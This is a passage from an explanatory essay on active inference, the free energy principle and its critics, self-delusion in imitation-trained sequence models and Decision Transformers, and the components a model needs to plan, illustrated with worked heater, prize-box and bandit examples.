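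The last kind is the strange particle, a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. It has to infer its own actions from its senses. For example, a controller whose circuit has no wire back from the switch can only infer from the rising temperature that the heater must be on. Its beliefs then cover two hidden causes, the state of the room and its own action. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles may be suited to describing sentient behaviour. They conclude that a fish that seems to an observer to be searching for food predicts, in its own model, that the water happens to carry it towards food, and its muscles make that prediction true.

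A simulated arm illustrates the idea. The model contains six hidden states that become active in turn, each associated with a place that attracts the fingertip. The model predicts the sensations of a finger drawn to these places one after another, forces on the joints cancel the prediction errors, and the arm traces something like handwritten letters. One internal state responded to downward strokes but not upward ones, both when the arm wrote and, slightly later, when the system only watched the same movement. The simulation shows that predictions plus something like reflexes are enough to produce organised movement, but it is far from showing that brains produce movement this way.

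The classification is also limited because it describes only how a system looks from outside. Friston and colleagues write that internal states are unobservable by construction, so one can only say that a particle looks as if it infers. There is also some dispute about the derivations. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) reports technical problems in the original formulation and unacknowledged differences from later versions. The distinction between systems with and without active states doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute.

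### The dark room

The dark room problem is the question of why an agent that acts to avoid surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised the sum of its prediction errors.

The standard reply is that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) separates the entropy of the sensory states themselves, $H[S]$, from their long-run average surprise under the agent's model $m$, written $H[S \mid m]$. If the thermometer reads "cold" every hour for a year, the sequence is predictable and has zero entropy, yet under the fixed prior of 0.9 each reading still has a surprise of 1.772 nats. Similarly, people expect light, food and company, so a dark room is highly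 surprising to them. It isn't surprising to a cave-dwelling animal, and Lundh, who thinks the dark-room objection fails, quotes Friston's remark that such animals are dark-room agents that really exist.

This deals with the cold room, but a room that reads "warm" every hour also has zero entropy, with a surprise of 0.186 each time, and nothing in $F$ gives the system a reason to leave it. Sun and Firestone (2020) raise a version of this objection. They note that people dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity, read poetry and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake, and they doubt that all of this is exploration that is useful later.

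Two groups gave different replies. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark appeal to precision, the weight that a prediction carries against conflicting evidence. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, and others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. Their ranking is not fixed, so a hunger striker's conviction can outweigh the prediction of a full stomach. In the heater example, precision keeps the belief above 0.387 when the thermometer reads "cold". In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead that an agent that minimises the error it expects over a long future has reason to explore now, because what it learns will make later errors smaller.

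Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call the appeal to optimism elegant and even poetic, but one can write down a prior that makes any behaviour unsurprising, including riding rollercoasters. Klein, in his reply to Sun and Firestone, makes the point with an example from linguistics. Several theories of syntax can cover the same sentences, yet some of them are false because they misdescribe how speakers produce those sentences. A theory of motivation has to explain how brains with limited space, speed and energy produce behaviour. The dark room problem is therefore a reason to demand more detail from the theory, not a refutation of it. Sims (2017) had already described the problem as a cluster of related worries, including whether the theory has any empirical content when stated at its most general.

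### A principle that applies to every living thing

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes up that worry in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). The free energy principle is the general claim behind active inference, that anything which persists as a distinct thing will look as if it minimises free energy. Byrnes calls it an unfalsifiable tautology. He doesn't think this alone is enough to dismiss it, since every proven theorem is a tautology. Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from the symmetries of physics, is one that physicists would keep running into even if they tried to avoid it. But Byrnes considers the free energy principle trivial, because he has yet to see a concrete claim about how the brain works that wasn't easier to state without it.

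His argument also limits what anyone can derive from the principle. The principle follows from little more than the premise that an organism keeps itself intact, so one can refute a claim that it implies organisms do some particular thing by imagining a simple system that keeps itself intact without doing that thing. The heater with the fixed prior, for example, keeps its readings in the range that is probable under its model, but by construction it never learns anything lasting about the weather, the window or itself. So the principle can't explain why an animal learns or what it learns, which requires facts about the animal.

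Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) concede much of this in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and not falsifiable as a mathematical statement, and they compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. They say such a description probably isn't useful in itself, but that a specific generative model of a specific creature can be false. That seems logically right to me, but it means that any evidence supports the specific models rather than the principle. If a simulated fish with a well-chosen prior swims like a real one, the result supports the choice of prior.

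Byrnes also doubts that the vocabulary helps with specific systems. His example is two thermostats that share a heater, which runs only when both call for heat. The room settles at the lower of the two settings, which is easy to see in terms of feedback. It is harder to work out in the vocabulary of active inference, where two models with different priors share one active state. This is an argument about convenience, and it rests partly on Byrnes's own experience of designing a control system. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) finds none of his arguments both valid and strong, although it too expects active inference to fail as a general theory of agency and to stay useful, as Newtonian mechanics has.

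Neuroscientists have made similar complaints. In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, Gomez-Marin warns that by seeking to understand everything in principle, "we may explain nothing in practice", and that a map of life doesn't contain life itself. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) answer that accusing someone of confusing the map with the territory is itself the fallacy.

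### Wanting and expecting

People can expect things they don't want, such as pain at a dental appointment, and want things they don't expect, such as winning the lottery. Byrnes thinks active inference can't accommodate such ordinary cases, because it uses one kind of quantity, the prior, for both expectations and desires. If a belief doesn't match the world, we should change the belief, but if the world doesn't match a goal, we have a reason to change the world.

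Defenders answer that words like "belief" are technical. *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you*, an online discussion of the theory, explains that a "belief" is any probability distribution over several variables, and that a goal is a distribution over future observations. This resolves Lundh's puzzlement about a bacterium with optimistic beliefs, since a distribution can describe a bacterium that has no opinions. The lottery ticket is still a problem, because a model with a single prior for "I win" would have to set it high to represent the wish and low to represent the odds. Versions of the theory that score future outcomes avoid this conflict by using one distribution for what the agent predicts under a plan and another for what it prefers. This restores the distinction between predicting and preferring an outcome, which the single prior blurred.

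The two routes also differ in what a system can learn from failure. If a prediction about the next reading is wrong, the reading shows what the prediction should have been. Byrnes points out that after an action fails, the system doesn't observe which other action would have worked better. Correcting predictions is thus a supervised learning problem, in which every example comes with its answer, while choosing actions is a reinforcement learning problem, in which the system has to try things out. One equation can cover both, but Byrnes argues that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for them. The heater example partly supports his argument, because the heater updates its belief by Bayes' rule but needs a rule from another source to control its switch.

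### Present error and future error

"Minimising prediction error by acting" can mean two different procedures. A system may hold optimistic beliefs and act on them, like the controller that gives "warm" a high probability and switches on the heater when the reading is colder. Or it may predict the errors it would meet under several courses of action and take the course with the smallest total. The second kind of system might compare heating now with heating overnight, sealing the window, or moving the lamp. It might also read a textbook to be wrong less often, or lock itself in a dark room, where little would happen that it hadn't predicted.

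Evidence for optimistic action is not evidence for the more elaborate procedure of comparing possible futures. Conclusive experiments showing that people move their arms by fulfilling predictions would still leave open whether they choose careers that way. In their replies to Sun and Firestone, Van de Cruys and colleagues rely on optimistic beliefs with high precision, while Seth and colleagues rely on a comparison of futures, so evidence for one reply doesn't support the other.

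The literature uses "active inference" both for action that reduces present free energy, $F$, and for action that minimises expected free energy, a score for possible futures. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) defines it as following the path of least expected free energy. In the paper on path integrals, by contrast, Friston and colleagues have the active states reduce present $F$ even in strange particles, whose behaviour appears to an observer to serve expected free energy. They describe the change from ordinary conservative particles to strange ones as a move from control to planning, and from homeostasis (correcting a disturbance) to allostasis (adjusting ahead of it). But they deliberately leave the time horizon vague, so a strange particle may look far ahead or hardly at all.

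How little foresight control needs is easiest to see with the earlier thermometer that shows degrees, where the model expects 18, the reading $x$ is 22 and the estimate $z$ settles at 20. Let $a$ be the power of the heater. The effect of $a$ on free energy runs through the reading:

$$\frac{dF}{da} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{da} = (x - z)\,\frac{dx}{da}$$

Here $x - z$ is 2, and more power raises the reading, so turning the heater down lowers $F$. As the reading falls, the estimate follows it until both reach 18 and the errors are zero. The controller never predicts a temperature. It needs only the sign of $dx/da$, which an engineer can build in, as evolution has built it into the arm's reflexes. Like the thermostat with the rewired heater, the controller would keep following the same rule if the sign were reversed, because nothing in it represents what its output does.

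If the heater takes an hour to affect the thermometer, the present reading, and therefore the present value of $F$, is the same whether the switch is on or off. A built-in rule can still operate the switch, but to choose between the two positions by their consequences, the system must predict the reading in an hour for each one.

Sometimes $F$ has to rise before it can reach a lower value. With the even prior, heating the room after a cold reading would first raise $F$, as calculated above. Updating the belief would then lower it to 0.598, below the initial 0.799. A system that accepts only immediate reductions would leave the heater off. To find the lower value, it would have to predict both the reading that the heater will produce and its own belief after that reading.

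## Why a model must not treat its own actions as evidence

To predict the effects of its actions, a system needs a model learned from data. A convenient source is a record of someone who already acts well, such as a log of an expert driver's steering and the car's camera footage. A network can learn from this log to predict the driver's next move, and an engineer can then use its predictions to steer the car. Even if the predictions are as good as the log allows, the car may drive badly, because the driver may have known things that aren't in the log.

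### Three guesses about a prize

A prize is in box A or box B with equal chance. An expert who knows where it is names the right box 90% of the time, each time independently, and a model learns these probabilities from the record of many games. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box named. When the expert says "A", Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta = A \mid a = A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

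Each "A" from the expert multiplies the odds in favour of box A by nine. After three of them the odds are 729 to 1, a probability of 0.9986. This calculation is correct as long as the expert gives the answers.

Now the expert leaves, and the model names boxes by sampling from its own predictions. It has no evidence yet, so it is equally likely to name either box first. Suppose it names A. If the model adds this "A" to its history as though the expert had said it, the probability it assigns to the prize being in A rises to 0.9, and the probability that it names A again rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After three A's, it assigns a probability of 0.9986 to the prize being in A, as before. But the actual probability is still 0.5, because the prize's location had no influence on what the model named. The model names the same box three times in a row in 73% of games, and in half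 of those the prize is in the other box.

The calculation went wrong by using $p(\theta \mid a)$ where it needed $p(\theta \mid do(a))$. Causal modellers write $do(a)$ for an intervention, an action that something sets from outside the mechanism that normally produces it. In the box game the two quantities are

$$p(\theta \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(a \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}, \qquad p(\theta \mid do(a)) = p(\theta)$$

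The factor $p(a \mid \theta)$ describes how the prize's location affects what the expert says. The location doesn't affect a coin toss, so the factor drops out, and the belief stays at 0.5 no matter how often the model names box A.

The two quantities are sometimes equal. If the expert were only guessing, $p(a \mid \theta)$ would be the same for both boxes and would cancel. If the model could see the prize, naming a box would add nothing to what it knew. The quantities are also equal if the action comes first, as when an assistant hears the name and then puts the prize in that box nine times in ten. Naming A then raises the probability that the prize is in A to 0.9. With one naming per game, the assistant and the expert would produce identical frequencies, so determining $p(\theta \mid do(a))$ also requires knowing whether the name affects where the prize is or the prize's location affects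 the name.

### Self-delusion and repeated mistakes

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their version, one box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the expert is never wrong. The model picks a box at random and, treating that choice as evidence, becomes certain of a prize, when the true chance is one half. They conclude that a system can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

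Control engineering and reinforcement learning mostly avoid this problem. Ortega and colleagues explain that the controller in these fields is not part of the probability model. An action only selects which distribution the next observation comes from, so it never counts as evidence about anything hidden. A sequence model learns to predict both actions and observations as items in one long string, so it can treat its own actions as evidence. The formula for a robot's surprise given its past observations and actions is also ambiguous, because its value depends on whether those actions count as evidence.

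Opening the box would settle the matter, but noisier feedback may not, as Ortega and colleagues show with a simulated five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, by six. A failure to pay out only divides those odds by three, so they double even when the pull loses.

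In one run of twenty rounds, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five payouts, although arm 1 was the best. In another run it ended up pulling mostly arm 2, and in a third it happened to settle on arm 1. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more widely and ended up mostly on arm 1 in all three runs. Three runs of each kind illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

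*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) shows when this happens. The experiment also used five arms, but varied how often the expert slips and how often the feedback is false. Two learners saw the same kind of history and used the same formula, except that one kept the expert's action probabilities in its posterior. After 2,000 steps, the learner that left them out matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative. The learner that kept them matched the expert under some settings, but under others it picked an arm at random, with a one-in-five chance of being right, and repeated it indefinitely. A small change in either error rate could make it fail.

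The box game shows why the change is so sharp. Suppose a buzzer signals whether each name was right, and the buzzer is correct with probability $r$. Naming A multiplies the odds on A by 9, and an error signal divides them by $r/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.8$ it divides them by 4, so the model becomes more confident in box A each time it names A and the buzzer signals an error. At $r = 0.95$ it divides them by 19, and the confidence falls. The threshold is $r = 0.9$, where the buzzer is as reliable as the expert. A less reliable expert lowers the threshold, which fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that their faulty learner coped with a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes.

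Engineers of self-driving cars encountered this problem before anyone explained it in causal terms. Several groups that Swamy and colleagues cite found that imitation-trained cars repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. In Swamy and colleagues' tests on simulated control tasks, learners trained only on the expert's record performed worse when given a longer history, the natural remedy for missing information, because the history also contained their own earlier actions.

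### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose changing how the model trains. In each practice game, the expert learns where the prize is and the model doesn't. The model gives a probability for each box, draws its own answer, and adds that answer to its history. The expert then reveals which box they would have named, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that box. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the loss depends on what the expert would have done rather than on what the model did. The model still trains on observations in the ordinary way.

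In these games the model's own answers are unrelated to where the prize is, so after the model has answered "A" three times, it should predict that the expert will say "A" with probability 0.5. A model trained on the old record would predict 0.90. Training on these games therefore makes the network treat its own actions as interventions, without anyone writing down a causal formula.

However, an expert has to be present during training. With only recorded games, if the model names B where the recording has A, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after B. Switching to another recording that begins with B doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this defect. In 2021 they left the purely offline case as an open problem, and they thought solving it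 would require assumptions about what the hidden factor might be.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a fix that doesn't require an expert. Its example is a trader who knows which way a stock is about to move and always profits. A model trained only on this trader's trades correctly predicts that all of them will make money, but it predicts the same about its own trades, half of which lose. If the model's trades and their results are added to the training data, it learns that its own purchases are not evidence about where the stock is heading. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes the delusion in the limit, and they observed less of it after retraining small models on simple games.

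This only works if the new data include what really happened. Ortega and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which a language model's own text is added to its training data. Retraining on that text would confirm the model's errors, because nothing in the text comes from outside the model.

### Language models that read their own text

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text usually had a reason for naming an author, so the model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues accordingly. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov compare this with "delusion of control", a psychiatric condition in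 which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

How much harm this does depends on the rest of the text. If the prompt quotes the title page, the fact is no longer hidden and the model's own tokens add no evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues expect the worst results where the context is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. Their remedy would take a lot of resources for dialogue, because every token would need two versions, one for text from the user and one for text from the model. A sequence of three binary symbols would then have 64 possible histories instead of 8. Labelling the model's text wouldn't be enough on its own, since training would also have to teach the network that text with this label isn't based on hidden knowledge.

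Experiments on language-model agents have come close to testing this question. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, in a text version of a small maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. When they inserted the first part of the model's written reasoning for one decision into another, the action tended to follow the inserted reasoning. But directly editing the network's internal activations had little effect on the action, even where those activations clearly encoded the relevant facts.

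So text that resembles the model's own reasoning can strongly influence what it does, even when the text came from a different situation. This is consistent with self-delusion, but other explanations are possible. The whole maze was visible at each step and the prompt didn't include earlier moves, so there was no hidden fact for the text to give false evidence about. A direct test would hide such a fact and compare how the model responds to the same sentence when it is presented as the user's and as the model's own.

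Okcu and colleagues also examined three cases of a different failure, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then moved into the wall anyway. Even when a model's beliefs are correct, whether through intervention or otherwise, it may not act on them.

Some newer designs try to make an agent rely more on the effects of its actions. For example, *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) has the model predict what a proposed change will accomplish and list ways it could fail before gathering evidence on either.

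### Confusing luck with skill

A record of mixed quality can also serve as a source of actions if the model is asked for the ones that went with success. Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021, works like this. During training it learns to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. In use, an operator enters a high reward as the target and the system takes whatever action the model predicts. When the reward $R$ is something one either gets or doesn't, Bayes' rule gives

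$$p(a \mid R) \propto p(a)\,p(R \mid a)$$

The system therefore picks each action in proportion to both how often it appears in the record and how often it succeeded. A good decision-maker would always pick the action most likely to succeed. This difference remains even if nobody in the record had hidden information.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a choice between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The record contains each option equally often. Among the episodes that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds took the sure option and one third took that gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies these proportions, so its average reward is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$, and more data only makes it copy them more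 exactly.

Selecting the episodes that went well removes those in which the same gamble lost, so the gamble always wins in the remaining data. Ortega and colleagues regard this as another case of self-delusion. The agent chooses the goal, but the model conditions on it as if it were an observed fact about the world, and so infers that the world is one in which the goal comes true. Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a target reliably achieves it only if the target gives no extra information about how the environment responds to actions. Total reward does not meet this condition whenever chance affects it.

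Their repair, called ESPER, replaces the reward that an episode happened to get with the average reward for behaviour of that kind. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Training rewards it for groups that help to predict the actions, and penalises it for groups that help to predict how the environment responds.
2. A second network learns the average reward in each group.
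3. A Decision Transformer trains on these averages in place of the actual rewards.

In the gambling example, the groups could be the three options. The gamble then has the label −2.5 even in episodes where it won.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with an ordinary Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the average future reward of each action. The best possible score on every task was 1. On the gambling task, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 and the other two methods scored 1.0. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57, Conservative Q-Learning 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. On Connect Four against an opponent that left one column undefended a fifth of the time, ESPER scored 0.99 and Conservative Q-Learning 0.61. The paper reports the Decision Transformer's Connect Four score as 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in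 another, so it is certain only that it scored below ESPER.

Conservative Q-Learning learned from the same fixed records but compared averages, and it avoided the bad gamble. The fault therefore lies in conditioning on the outcome rather than in learning from records. ESPER, however, needs a decent model of how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that its first stage can be sensitive to settings and can produce different groups from one run to the next.

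A model that conditions on success can also be too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever comes later, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, an opening diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two times in three. If it opened with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the other two rounds and win, but it makes its first choice as if its later ones would be as random as those of the players in the record.

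Retraining the model on its own games helps here as well. The odds of an opening diamond start at 1 to 2. They double each time the model trains on its latest games and conditions on winning again, because it now always follows an opening diamond with two more. After three rounds of retraining, the odds are 4 to 1.

### What a record of experiments can teach

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that it is possible to learn to act from a record, provided that the record shows someone experimenting and the learner can later run its own experiments.

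Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of causal influences in every episode. The agent could set variables and watch what happened to the others. After a few steps of exploration, it received the name of one variable to make as high as possible. The agent learned only by imitating an expert that set each variable in turn, worked out the pattern from the results, and chose the best intervention. In the training records, D never influenced E, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, D strongly influenced E.

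The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations. A follow-up test showed that the agent had to intervene during the test episodes rather than only watch. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen anyone experiment on that combination.

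This is consistent with the box calculation because the expert here starts out knowing no more than the agent. If the person in the record doesn't know where the prize is, shakes both boxes, and names the one that rattles, the record contains the reason for the choice. A model that imitates this person learns to shake the boxes first, and the rattle it hears is real evidence. Imitation fails when the person looked inside the box before the recording began.

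Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a text puzzle, one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object was correct, and the model could run experiments to identify that feature. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the features. The model then solved new puzzles that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model can do with a good prompt rather than how it typically behaves.

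Lampinen and colleagues present these results as qualifying Judea Pearl's claim that a system which only fits observed data can't get beyond association. They reply that reading about an experiment doesn't turn its results into mere observations, and that the internet is full of people describing what they tried and what happened. That seems a fair answer as far as learning to experiment goes. They accept that active learning is often better, that hidden causes remain a problem, and that their causal patterns were small and free of feedback loops. It is an open question how well the method carries over to messier environments.

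### Agents that don't know what they did

The model discussed so far knows which action it took but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Much of the active inference literature instead assumes an agent that, like the strange particle, has to infer its own actions. The rival view in motor control is that the brain keeps an efference copy, a duplicate of each command to the muscles. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel with interventions, because the copy lets the sensory system discount changes that the body caused. This discounting is one proposed explanation of why people can't tickle themselves.

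*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares action-aware and action-unaware agents in simulation. Both chose among fixed sequences of moves and had to learn where each move led. The action-aware agent knew its past moves and only had to evaluate future ones. The action-unaware agent also had to infer which sequence it was already carrying out from the places it had visited.

Ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents each spent 100 episodes in a T-shaped maze. The action-aware agents all reached the goal from episode 33 onwards, apart from a few lapses. The action-unaware agents did so from episode 36, with slightly more mistakes overall. On a three-by-three grid, all agents of both kinds first succeeded together at episodes 37 and 38. Success rates then fell below 50% in some episodes before recovering to mostly above 60%, and they fell further for the action-unaware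 agents.

An agent can legitimately infer an action from its effects, but not a hidden fact from an action chosen without knowledge of that fact. The scores were also nearly equal partly because of the tasks. The agents could always see where they were, and each move had a fixed result, so two successive positions were usually enough to identify the move. The comparison doesn't show how well action-unaware agents would perform when either they or someone else could have caused a change.

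An agent that doesn't know its own actions also needs a good deal more computation. It keeps a separate account of its past for every action sequence it might have been following, up to 64 in the T-maze and 256 on the grid, while an action-aware agent keeps only one. The number multiplies with each additional step, and the paper concludes that this currently prevents action-unaware agents from scaling to larger environments.

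## The parts a model needs in order to plan

A model that treats its own actions as interventions avoids drawing false conclusions from them, but it still needs a way to choose an action. To plan, it must predict where each action would lead and compare the results. This takes five parts: an estimate of the present state, a transition model that gives the next state from the present state and an action, rollouts (simulated sequences of future states), a score for comparing them, and either a search over actions or a policy learned from the rollouts. A plain variational autoencoder has only a limited version of the first part.

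### Two hours in a cold room

A room is cold, and its heater can be on or off for each of the next two hours. If $s$ is the state of the room, $a$ the action and $s'$ the state an hour later, the transition model $p(s' \mid s, a)$ consists of four probabilities:

| Action | Cold room becomes warm | Warm room stays warm |
|---|---|---|
| heat | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| wait | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each hour that ends with the room warm adds 1 to the score, and each hour of heating subtracts 0.6. The rollout of the plan "heat, wait" starts with the room cold. After an hour of heating, the room is warm with probability 0.8. After an hour of waiting, it is warm with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. The plan's expected score is therefore $0.8 + 0.58 - 0.6 = 0.78$.

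| Plan | Warm after hour 1 | Warm after hour 2 | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, wait | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| heat, heat | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| wait, heat | 0.1 | 0.815 | 0.6 | 0.315 |
| wait, wait | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.26 |

Heating for a second hour adds 0.34 to the expected number of warm hours but costs another 0.6. Heating only in the second hour costs as much as heating only in the first, but leaves the room cold after the first hour nine times in ten.

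This calculation depends on the room being cold. In a warm room, "heat, wait" scores 1.02 and "wait, wait" scores 1.22. A system that is unsure of the state should wait twice only if it gives "warm" a probability above 0.72. With an even prior and the earlier warm-or-cold thermometer, that probability is 0.818 after a "warm" reading and 0.111 after a "cold" one, so the system should wait twice only after a "warm" reading. An autoencoder's encoder can supply this estimate, but it treats each reading as unrelated to the one before. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of that field, describes agents that compute their internal state from the previous internal state, the last action and the new observation.

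An autoencoder has no transition model. It can generate a typical reading, but with the same probabilities whether the heater is on or off. It would therefore predict that all four plans leave the room equally warm, and the cheapest, waiting twice, would always win. A model that predicts change over time has the same problem unless it also conditions on the action. If a forecaster learns from a record in which the heater was on half the time, regardless of the temperature, it will correctly predict that a cold room is warm an hour later 45% of the time, but this doesn't help in deciding whether to heat. The model also needs the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, do(a))$, which describe what happens when the action is set by intervention. If the people who kept the record turned the heater on whenever they expected guests, some of the recorded warmth came from the guests, and a model that attributed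 it all to the heater would overestimate the heater's effect.

Rollouts matter when an action's benefits come later. If the cost of heating rises to 0.75, heating scores 0.05 over one hour and waiting scores 0.1, so a system that looks one hour ahead will wait. Over two hours, "heat, wait" scores 0.63 and "wait, wait" only 0.26, because some of the warmth lasts into the second hour. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, planning requires a model to generate hypothetical observations, while perception only requires it to explain actual ones. A rollout uses each prediction as the input for the next, so early errors carry over to later steps.

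The predictions alone don't determine which plan is best. If the penalty for heating is 0.3, heating for both hours becomes the best plan, scoring 1.12 against 1.08 for "heat, wait", although the predicted temperatures haven't changed. An autoencoder's loss measures only how well the model accounts for a reading, so a cold reading in a cold room can have a very low loss even when the goal is a warm room. Reinforcement learning scores plans by expected total reward, and active inference scores them by expected free energy.

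Finally, the model needs a way to find the plan with the best score. With two options each hour, there are four possible plans for two hours but almost 17 million for 24 hours. If the model has a small set of distinct states, the search can work backwards from the goal. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) does this in a small arcade game. Its method first rules out transitions to states that carry a penalty. It then runs the remaining transitions backwards in time to find the fewest steps from the present state to any goal, and drops next states from which no path leads to a goal. This requires precise beliefs about which state the system is in. Other methods, including those used by the robots described below, sample a limited number of plans.

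A system can also read the thermometer again after the first hour and make a new plan. If it has heated the room, it then waits if the room is warm and heats again if the room is still cold. With a perfectly reliable thermometer, this raises the expected score from 0.78 to 0.80. A system that has learned the resulting rule, "heat when cold, wait when warm", can act without the transition model. Murphy distinguishes decision-time planning, which compares futures before each action, from background planning, which uses the model beforehand to improve a policy.

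*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues, 2026) ranks models of engineering structures in a similar order, from those that estimate the present state, through those that forecast, to those that compare actions. One of the paper's simulated agents has all the parts needed to plan. It moves a weight among ten positions on a beam to bend the beam as much as possible, while the supports at the ends change at random. It receives readings from only three noisy sensors and learns from experience which readings go with which hidden states. Its transition model predicts the weight's position exactly and assumes a 90% chance that the supports stay as they are, although they change less than 10% of the time. The agent then scores each position by expected free energy and uses the scores to choose where to move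 the weight.

### From the autoencoder's loss to a sequence loss

A system can learn a state estimate and a transition model together by minimising free energy over a sequence. The transition model takes the place of the fixed prior $p(z)$ in the autoencoder's loss:

$$F_{1:T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big) - \ln p(x_t \mid z_t) \Big]$$

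Here $q(z_t)$ is the estimate of the current state from the observations and actions so far. The first step has no predecessor, so it keeps a fixed prior. The divergence now measures how far the new estimate is from the model's prediction, given the previous state and action. Minimising it trains the transition model to predict the encoder's output and the encoder to produce predictable codes.

After an hour of heating the cold room, the transition model predicts "warm" with probability 0.8, and a "warm" reading has a surprise of 0.274 nats. After an hour of waiting, the same reading has a surprise of 1.309 nats. An autoencoder with an even prior gives 0.598 nats in both cases. The state estimates also differ. If the thermometer reads "cold" after an hour of heating, the probability that the room is warm is 0.333 under the sequence model and 0.111 under the autoencoder. With one hour left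 and heating at its original cost of 0.6, it is better to wait if that probability is 0.333 but to heat if it is 0.111, so the autoencoder's fixed prior wrongly leads to heating.

In *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, Hu (2022) derives a bound of this kind for self-driving cars. The training data are recordings of expert drivers, and the bound has a term for plausible actions as well as terms for reconstructions and transitions, so the model learns a driving policy along with the dynamics.

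The sequence loss, like the autoencoder's, only measures how well a model fits its data. Something else has to provide the score and the choice, and researchers usually build such systems this way.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, attached a controller to a variational autoencoder and a predictive memory. Their first task was a video game in which a car follows a randomly generated track. They built the system in four steps:

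1. Record 10,000 episodes of a car that acts at random.
2. Train an autoencoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers, $z$.
3. Train a recurrent network, the memory, to predict the probabilities of the next $z$ from the present $z$, the action and its own hidden state $h$, which carries information from earlier frames.
4. Evolve a controller that computes the steering, acceleration and braking from $z$ and $h$ with a linear formula. The controller has 867 parameters, against more than four million in the autoencoder.

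Only the controller had access to the reward. The task counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 tracks. With $z$ alone, the controller averaged 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer to the controller raised the average to 788. With both $z$ and $h$, the linear controller averaged 906, and its scores varied far less from track to track.

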